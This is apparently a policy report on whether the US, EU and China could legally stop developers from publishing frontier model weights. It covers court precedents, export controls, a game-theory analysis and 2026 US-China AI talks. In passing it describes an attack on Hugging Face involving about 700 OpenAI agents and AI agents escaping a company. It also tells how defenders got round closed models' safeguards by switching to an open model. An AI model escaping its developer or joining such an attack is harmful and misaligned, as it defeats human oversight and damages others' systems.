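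The *Spycatcher* case shows how a publication ban can become unlawful once the secret is out. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, wrote a memoir full of secrets, and in July 1986 English judges barred the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from printing his revelations. A year later an American publisher released the book, and British travellers brought copies home. In 1991 the Strasbourg court decided by 14 votes to 10 that the orders had been acceptable during the first year. It decided unanimously that they had violated Article 10 once the book was on sale in America, because the information was no longer secret. A European ban on Heron would face the same objection if the weights leaked abroad. If a foreign developer published an equivalent model instead, the owner could make a similar but weaker argument, since Heron itself would still be secret.

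The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression and says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". It permits limits on both if they are proportionate and respect the essence of the right. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the channels of the Russian state broadcaster RT, including online. RT's French subsidiary sued, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban that July, partly because it was temporary and reversible. A government could also make a restriction on Heron temporary and reversible.

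Some national rules limit governments more strictly. German judges read their constitution's statement that "there shall be no censorship" as a ban on making authors submit their work before they publish it. British ministers may use export controls to stop someone from making information public only when necessary, and only as far as necessary. European law is as unsettled as American law on whether model weights count as expression. But the Strasbourg court has applied Article 10 to equipment, ruling in 1990 for a Swiss company that wanted to receive Soviet television with a satellite dish.

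### What the EU requires of open-weight models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates models but doesn't require anyone to get permission to publish them. A developer that gives away a modest model under a genuinely free licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

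This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk, and Heron, at 10^26, is at ten times that threshold. Its owner would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold. The owner would also have to test Heron (including by attacking it), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft, though protecting them makes little sense once they are public. A developer in Beijing has the same duties if it offers such a model in the EU, even for free. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, would have been below the threshold, although the Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it considers the model just as capable as those above the threshold.

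A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that misuse of a model is hard to monitor after release. For open-weight models, it therefore focuses on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on them. Mistral, the most prominent European developer of such models, reportedly committed to the code early.

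The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Moonshot's revenue is about $300 million a year, and 3% of that is $9 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million.

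The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model, but once the weights are public, withdrawal does not remove the existing copies. The duty to notify officials is more useful, because they may hear about a model while it is still in training. But the developer does not have to wait for their approval before publishing it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would mainly delay the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. They would keep the 10^25 presumption and the power to withdraw models.

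### The bird flu papers

Unlike the AI Act, European export law can require someone to get a licence before publishing. The best-known example involves a virus.

In 2011 two scientists separately made strains of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, sent his to *Nature*. The US government had helped pay for both projects.

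That December an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this, but the journals chose to wait, and in January 2012 the researchers agreed to pause their work. In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

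The Dutch government could do more than give advice, because an EU regulation on dual-use goods covers dangerous viruses and the technology for making them. Officials told Fouchier that sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, would be an export and needed a licence. He first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

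Erasmus went to court anyway, to establish that it had never needed a licence. The regulation exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and Erasmus thought that both exemptions applied. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It found that the project had a practical aim, to learn how the virus could become airborne, and that Fouchier had combined well-known methods to reach a new result. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set this ruling aside on procedural grounds, because Erasmus already had its licence and could gain nothing more from the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

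If the Dutch government had refused, it could have kept Fouchier's methods out of *Science*, at least until a court intervened. Kawaoka's paper would still have appeared five days later. Fouchier had altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka had put one of its proteins on the pandemic flu virus of 2009. Readers would still have learned that airborne spread was possible and one way to achieve it, though not everything Fouchier knew.

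A European government might be able to treat Heron as the Dutch treated the virus. Uploading the weights to a public website would count as an export, because the regulation covers making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. The weights would also have to be on a control list, or a member state would have to add its own licence requirement, which the regulation permits on grounds of public security. Heron's owner would then claim the public-domain exemption. If other judges followed the Haarlem court's reasoning, that claim would fail for a first upload, because a file enters the public domain only when somebody publishes it.

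### China can stop a release

China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, has no doubt that the government can stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. That seems right, although officials may not have looked closely at each model before it came out.

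China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to it, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Using other powers, the state planning agency ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The authorities had also investigated whether Manus and other startups that had moved abroad had broken export law. A Chinese developer would therefore take a bigger risk than an American one by moving abroad to publish its models.

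Özcan and colleagues describe China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which apply to both open and closed models, as concerned mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Until this autumn, China's AI rules mostly dealt with issues like these rather than restricting the development or sharing of models.

### Why Beijing lets companies publish

China is short of advanced chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as telling investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. A company that publishes its weights can keep more of its chips for training, because customers can run the model on chips they find themselves. Publication also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware to a model once they have its weights. They need the help, since Liang estimates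 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Publishing model weights also wins foreign users. *Two Loops*, Luong's 2026 paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. A manager at Zhipu (Z.ai) said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to publish its weights to enter the US market.

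A third reason is independence from suppliers. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run an open-weight model offline, on secret data, and nobody can cut them off as the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's customers in June. This is a good reason to share weights inside China, but it doesn't require sharing them abroad. If Beijing came to value independence more than foreign users, it could keep the best weights inside the country.

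Companies might also stop publishing models even if no government orders them to. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an argument within Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted income from the API.

### Plans to keep the best weights at home

In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed sorting the technology into three tiers:

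| Tier | Control |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | The developer files a notice with the regulator |
| Strategic and frontier technology | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology that affects national security | Normally no open release, or release only within a tightly controlled group |

Huang Li, another scholar whom Cheung and Wang discuss, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The weapons criterion is close to what American proposals for a narrow licence try to cover. The computer criterion would cover many more models than Huang may intend, because GLM-5.2 and other published models can already find such weaknesses.

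In June and early July, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open, according to the Reuters report. One of its sources said officials had talked about making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), summarising the *Financial Times*, adds that the ministry was considering barring foreigners from downloading the best models' weights while still letting them use the models online. Companies reportedly warned that they would lose foreign customers if controls were tightened. If the ministry had adopted that plan in July, nobody abroad could have lawfully downloaded Kimi K3.

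### What did Xi Jinping commit to?

Xi made his call for openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, in the middle of these consultations. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, the *Wall Street Journal* and other newspapers took it as an endorsement of open-source models. Two days later Alibaba announced that it would release Qwen 3.8 openly, after keeping the previous version closed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that leaders of Chinese AI companies at the conference reported no government pressure to close their models, but it suggests that the consensus for open weights may be less durable than they believe.

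Webster reads the speech differently. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and originally referred to sharing technology in general. In the speech, Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He expects officials to block releases only when they see a security risk that outweighs the benefits and that they cannot reduce in another way.

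He thinks a disastrous cyberattack using a Chinese model might lead to a ban, as might a demonstration that a model can help create a new pathogen. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches its citizens closely online. Officials may also feel they have time to watch what happens, because American companies are ahead and will probably meet any new danger first.

Webster asked in August whether Beijing would accept the open release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. By November, Chinese officials had given at least a partial answer by not preventing the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. They did not stop it even though, according to Reuters, they were deeply worried about what Mythos could do to Chinese software.

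### The rules of October 2026

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. They accepted comments until 15 November, and no final version had appeared by early December. But one part took effect at once. Until the new catalogue is in force, anyone who wants to export a listed technology must first register the transaction, including who will receive the technology and in which country. This requirement fits poorly with openly released models, because anyone can download them.

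The best explanation of the draft is a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the post, a large model is on the list if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than 2 trillion weights, or is among the ten most capable in the world. Heron, with exactly 10^26 operations and a trillion weights, would narrowly miss the first two criteria but would almost certainly meet the third.

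Unlike a fixed number of operations, the top-ten criterion does not become outdated as training gets cheaper, because the ranking changes as models improve. However, a model that can help design a virus does not become safe when ten others surpass it. The ministries would also have to decide whose ranking to use.

For most listed models, the draft would demand little in practice:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
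|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Needs a licence, but gets it automatically |
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Exports a model trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category | Forbidden |
| Exports technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Forbidden |
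| Shares something that is already public | Outside the rules |

Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that companies publishing AI technology could in most cases export as soon as they had reported it. That is much milder than the ban on foreign downloads that officials discussed in July. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that some controls had changed after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns.

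A week later the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and could publish their models and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Overseas* (Cailian Press, 2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released. So companies can register models before publishing them, which gives the ministry a chance to object before the models are public.

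The spokesperson said the controls on AI were meant to keep tools for cyberattacks away from criminals and other non-state groups, and to encourage openness and cooperation. The second is a strange purpose for an export control, but it helps explain the automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), also from Reuters, suggests that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while Beijing learned more about what was leaving the country.

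The draft fits Webster's reading better than the view that Xi had settled the matter in July, since a government firmly committed to open release would hardly need to list the technology. American export rules do not cover published weights, so officials in Washington would need a new rule before they could stop anyone from releasing them. Once the Chinese catalogue is in force, the ministry could perhaps stop a release by no longer granting the licence automatically. Catherine Thorbecke likewise argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can.

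### Legal power and willingness

| Government | Power to stop someone publishing weights | What it has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Doubtful, because of the First Amendment | Restricted two closed models for 18 days, and left open weights out of its review |
| EU and its members | Considerable, if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate | Requires developers to test the largest models, without advance permission to publish |
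| China | Almost unlimited over companies in China | Requires registration, and plans automatic licences for most open releases |

China has the most power over open weights, and its decision would matter most because the best open-weight models are Chinese. So far it has chosen to let companies publish them. The United States has acted more abruptly than any other government, but against closed models, which are easier to control. Restricting them also raises fewer constitutional problems than restricting publication.

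European governments have more legal freedom than the US government to restrict the release of models, and they already accept that developers must deal with a model's risks before releasing it. However, they have few developers to regulate. France could stop Mistral from publishing a model, subject to the courts, but people would download a stronger one already available from China. The EU could fine a Chinese company and bar it from the European market, which would hurt a developer that sells subscriptions in Europe much more than one that only gives its weights away.

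China's freedom from judicial review would also make its promises less secure. The ministry could begin refusing licences for frontier weights within days of an agreement, and could resume granting them just as quickly, without persuading a legislature or a court. An American licensing law might take years to pass and survive its first lawsuits. After that, a president who wanted to abandon it would have to get Congress to repeal it or stop enforcing it, which the press would notice.

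## Do the United States and China want the same restrictions?

Both governments say they fear what criminals could do with a powerful model, but they disagree about which of them should make concessions. American companies have far more computing power and sell the best closed models, while Chinese companies publish the best open-weight ones. The United States would therefore lose more from a limit on training, and China from a limit on publishing weights.

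### American interests

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who represents the United States in the AI talks with China, wants above all to keep his country ahead in AI. In June he said that China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" on AI, worse than safety problems or job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that China was willing to talk because the United States was in the lead. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

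The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. In Luong's comparison of the largest American and Chinese training runs of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 1.5 × 10^25, a ratio of 33 to 1. A treaty that capped training at 10^26 operations would have blocked Grok 4 but allowed Alibaba a run more than six times as large as Qwen3-Max, so the US government would have given up its main advantage by agreeing to it.

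Many American companies oppose a ban on publishing frontier weights, although it looks like a better deal for the United States, whose strongest models are closed anyway. The open letter that Microsoft published in July warned policymakers against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. It also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The signatories include chipmakers and cloud companies, which earn money whichever model their customers run. OpenAI and Google signed too, although they sell closed models. Anthropic is not on the list. If China accepted the same ban, the companies could no longer argue that innovation would move there, but their arguments about competition and defence would be unaffected.

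The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that on 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised American companies for using Chinese open-weight models. They named DoorDash, which had signed the letter in July, as well as Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also proposed building up American open models to compete with them, which would put more American weights on the internet.

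Other Americans want to slow development itself. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown to improve safety. In the same essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world" (quoted in Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Anyone who holds both views needs either China to slow down too or the US to be far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

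Amodei took the idea to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check that they were all keeping their promises, and after that a global alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, and that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing rules they propose.

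Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and any system that shows warning signs listed in the bill, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is much more likely now that Democrats have won both houses, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

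Trump shows no sign of wanting an agreement to restrict AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department).

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, made the strategic case for this position in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He wrote that if the United States slowed itself down with rules, other countries would not follow them, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Anthropic had recently proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. Sacks's argument is good against rules that bind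 only Americans but much weaker against an agreement that also binds China, although he would presumably doubt that China would keep it.

### Chinese interests

According to Roytburg, looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Lim and Kok report that Beijing takes safety seriously in its public statements but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. China would therefore care a great deal about how a limit on training was designed. An equal cap on the size of training runs would hold back American companies first, whereas a limit that the United States enforced by withholding chips from China would hold back Chinese companies.

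A ban on publishing weights would deprive China of one of its best ways to win foreign users, who are drawn partly by price. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index at a quarter of the price, according to Luong. Under such a ban, American and Chinese companies could both still sell hosted access, but some foreign customers do not trust a Chinese company with their data.

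Xi's stated worry is loss of control. In Washington in September he called for AI to remain "always under human control", and he repeated the point in November. Such statements are easy to make, and he did not name a limit he would accept on either occasion. But China has reason to worry. The attack on Hugging Face in July involved about 700 OpenAI agents. Agents that escape from an American company could just as easily break into Chinese computers, and China cannot protect itself from that by regulating its own developers.

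Each side also sees the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Bessent thinks China is talking because it is behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both governments have little reason to make concessions now if they expect to be stronger next year.

### Restrict or publish

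A simple game shows when these interests would allow a deal. Suppose the United States and China each have a model like Heron, and each government decides whether its developer may publish the weights. Three made-up numbers describe what is at stake for each country:

- *G* is the gain from being the only one to publish, mostly in foreign users and influence.
- *L* is the loss from being the only one to restrict.
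- *H* is the harm each country suffers from misuse if anybody publishes. It is no greater if both publish, because attackers need only one model.

If both restrict, each gets 0. If both publish, neither gains users from the other, so each gets −*H*. Let *G* = *L* = 3 and *H* = 2. The first number in each cell is the United States' result, and the second is China's.

| | China restricts | China publishes |
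|---|---|---|
| **US restricts** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **US publishes** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

The United States does better by publishing whether China restricts (1 instead of 0) or publishes (−2 instead of −5). China is in the same position, so both publish and get −2, although each would get 0 if both restricted. A promise to restrict isn't enough to solve this *prisoner's dilemma*, because each side gains by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it.

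Now suppose misuse is more damaging, and *H* is 5.

| | China restricts | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US restricts** | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| **US publishes** | −2, −8 | −5, −5 |

The United States now prefers to restrict if China restricts (0 instead of −2), and still prefers to publish if China publishes. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side wants to restrict as long as the other will. It arises when *H* is greater than *G*; when *H* is positive but smaller than *G*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Many signatories of the July letter would reject both versions. They think open weights do more good than harm, even for defence, so *H* would be negative and a restriction pointless.

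Even in an assurance game, a government will restrict only if it is confident enough that the other side will. The confidence it needs is

*L / (L + H − G)*

which is 3/5, or 60%, in the second table. If the United States thought there was only an even chance that China would restrict, it would publish, and China would reason in the same way.

### What would change the game

A deal would work only if both governments feared the harm, *H*, from an open-weight model. A demonstration that such a model can help a novice make a pandemic virus would raise *H* for every country, because the virus would spread across borders. Hacking might not affect both countries equally. If criminals used Chinese models mostly against American companies, *H* would be high for the United States and low for China. China would then publish its models regardless of what the United States did, and the United States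 would have no reason to restrict its own.

Other countries can reduce the gain, *G*, by penalising whoever publishes. In the first table, any penalty greater than 1 on a country that publishes alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The House chairs' proposal would be a small penalty, because Chinese developers would lose some American customers. It would work better as an incentive if China could escape it by restricting dangerous models, but the chairs object to the models for being Chinese.

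Suppose France would publish a similar model within months, so that half the harm in the second table would happen even if the United States and China both restricted. Each would then do better by publishing alone (−2) than by restricting together (−2.5), and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments would have to include the next-best developers to make their deal stable.

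If Bessent is right about the stakes, a country that stops training models while its rival continues could lose much more than a country whose rival publishes a model. When a rival publishes a model, a country loses some customers but can respond by publishing its own. If *L*, the loss from being left behind, were 50 instead of 3, a government would have to be about 96% sure that the other side would also restrict before doing so itself. A limit on development therefore needs much better verification than a limit on publication, especially since nobody can publish a model in secret.

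Governments would face the same choice with each new generation of models. In the first table, a country that breaks a deal gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round, because the other side publishes too. A government that gives each round at least a third as much weight as the one before therefore gains nothing overall by breaking the deal. But the prospect of retaliation only deters a government that expects later rounds. Someone who sees AI as a race with a winner, after which "nothing else would matter", has less to fear from it.

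China's decisions in 2026 suggest that it does not want to restrict AI models whenever the United States does. American companies kept the weights of their strongest models private for commercial reasons, and China still allowed Moonshot to publish Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. This is only moderate evidence, because the American companies had promised nothing and could have published their weights at any time. It also concerns models whose main danger is hacking. China might choose differently if a model could help someone make a biological virus.

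The real game is also less symmetrical than the tables. American companies make money from closed models, so the United States loses much less than the 3 in the tables by keeping the best weights private. China has more to lose from a mutual restriction and would probably want something in return, such as chips. The United States has offered little. The best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as they tried to develop their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A better chip might interest China more, but it would also reduce the American lead.

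### What the two governments agreed in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that China and the United States would hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, and China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first round of the dialogue. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

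After Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban. China confirmed both the channel and the dialogue in its own statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

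The White House promised another exchange by November. On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of talks.

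Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought "minimum guardrails" were a good idea but that they had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also spoke against strong regulation on the same day. Bessent was more specific on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise is broader because it also covers minor decisions.

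The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence on AI. In it, Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for human control, with no mention of the military. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military promise will work.

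| Result | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials exchange views on risks and benefits | Any limit on training or publishing models |
| Incident channel | Each side can warn the other of a serious incident | What counts as an incident, and what happens after a warning |
| Exchange on testing | Officials expect to compare methods | A duty to test, or to hold back a model that fails |
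| "Minimum guardrails" | Both leaders like the idea, according to Trump | What the guardrails are |
| Human control of military decisions | A person takes part in at least the major ones, according to Bessent | Civilian models, and any way of checking |

If Heron's owner announced that it would publish the model's weights, none of these agreements would forbid it, whether the owner was in the United States or China. The owner's government might not have to warn the other government. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel, and the planned release of a model may not count as an incident.

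A channel is also useful only if somebody answers. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff the new channel.

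### Countries that rely on other people's models

In July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries. No major Western democracy joined. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

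The US government opposes international bodies with power over AI, so it is very unlikely to join one. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to regulate AI. It will discuss AI directly with China, which suits a two-country deal but makes it harder to include other countries.

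Most countries can't train a frontier model, and many of them use open-weight models so that no foreign company or government can cut them off. If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing model weights, they would keep their best models and other countries would have to rent access from them. European politicians who called the June shutdown of Fable a "kill switch" would not welcome that.

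These countries also need to defend themselves. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to defend against the attack in July with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Better access for trusted defenders might have solved that problem, but a small country's emergency team would have to persuade an American company to trust it in the middle of an attack.

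Countries without frontier developers cannot prevent a deal between the United States and China, which have most of them. But the few that can build strong models, such as France, could shorten the deal's effect by publishing their own, and the rest could offer hosting. A narrow agreement, such as one covering only models that help people make biological weapons, would give these countries less reason to do so, because everyone could still download models for medicine, software and most other work. The members could also promise not to cut off hosted access for political reasons, although after June the United States would have trouble making that promise believable.

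### Is a narrow deal possible?

Pessimists can point to the governments' actions during the talks. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent insisted afterwards that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

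Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system was easily achievable but that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change". He also noted that the companies that build the models had no part in it. His assessment has been accurate so far. Between May and November, the two governments agreed to nothing that would have lost either of them customers, chips or training time.

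Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told the same reporters that an alert system does not require the two sides to trust each other first, because it rests on "shared vulnerabilities". That reasoning could also support a limit on publication, since neither government wants a terrorist group to have a model that can design a virus, whichever country the model comes from. China's commerce ministry justified its October export rules partly by the need to keep tools for cyberattacks away from criminals, and American supporters of a licence for dangerous models have a similar aim.

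The pessimists are probably right about limits on development, because each government fears that it would lose the race by slowing down. They are probably also right about limits on models that can hack. Both governments want such models for themselves, cyber defenders need them, and Chinese companies have already published some.

Biological weapons are a better subject for a deal, because *H* is high for both countries and *G* could be low. Hardly any customer chooses a model for its ability to make pathogens more dangerous. If developers could remove that ability before publishing, and make it hard to put back, they could obey the restriction and keep almost all their foreign users. Otherwise, China would have to keep whole models offline to restrict one ability, and the gain from publishing would be as large as it is now. The planned exchange on testing could help the two governments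 find out whether developers can remove the ability, since the governments would need to agree on how to tell whether a model has it.

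## How could an agreement limit the development of models, and could it be checked?

To train a frontier model, a developer needs computing power, data and good training methods. Inspectors would struggle to track data, which is easy to copy, or methods, which people can carry in their heads, but they could count chips more easily. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement to halt work on AI much smarter than people, point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print those processors' finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, so production may not stay this concentrated.

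Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses a lot of land and electricity, and the press often reports on it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

In the United States, a limit on training would also raise fewer First Amendment problems than a ban on publishing, because Heron's owner could still share any information with anyone. A cap on every large training run would not single out a speaker, even if the owner argued that training is how it creates its expression. The owner might have a stronger claim for compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which would require it to pay the owner.

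### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so the limits they propose are far stricter than anything the United States and China have discussed. An Executive Council, at first made up of just those two countries, would run the agreement. Both would have to consent to any action, and either could veto a decision of the technical body that handles daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but only for 30 days.

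The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs an advance report, approved methods, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Less than 10^22 operations | No restriction |

Heron's 10^26 operations are a hundred times the limit, and DeepSeek-R1's total is about four times the limit. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

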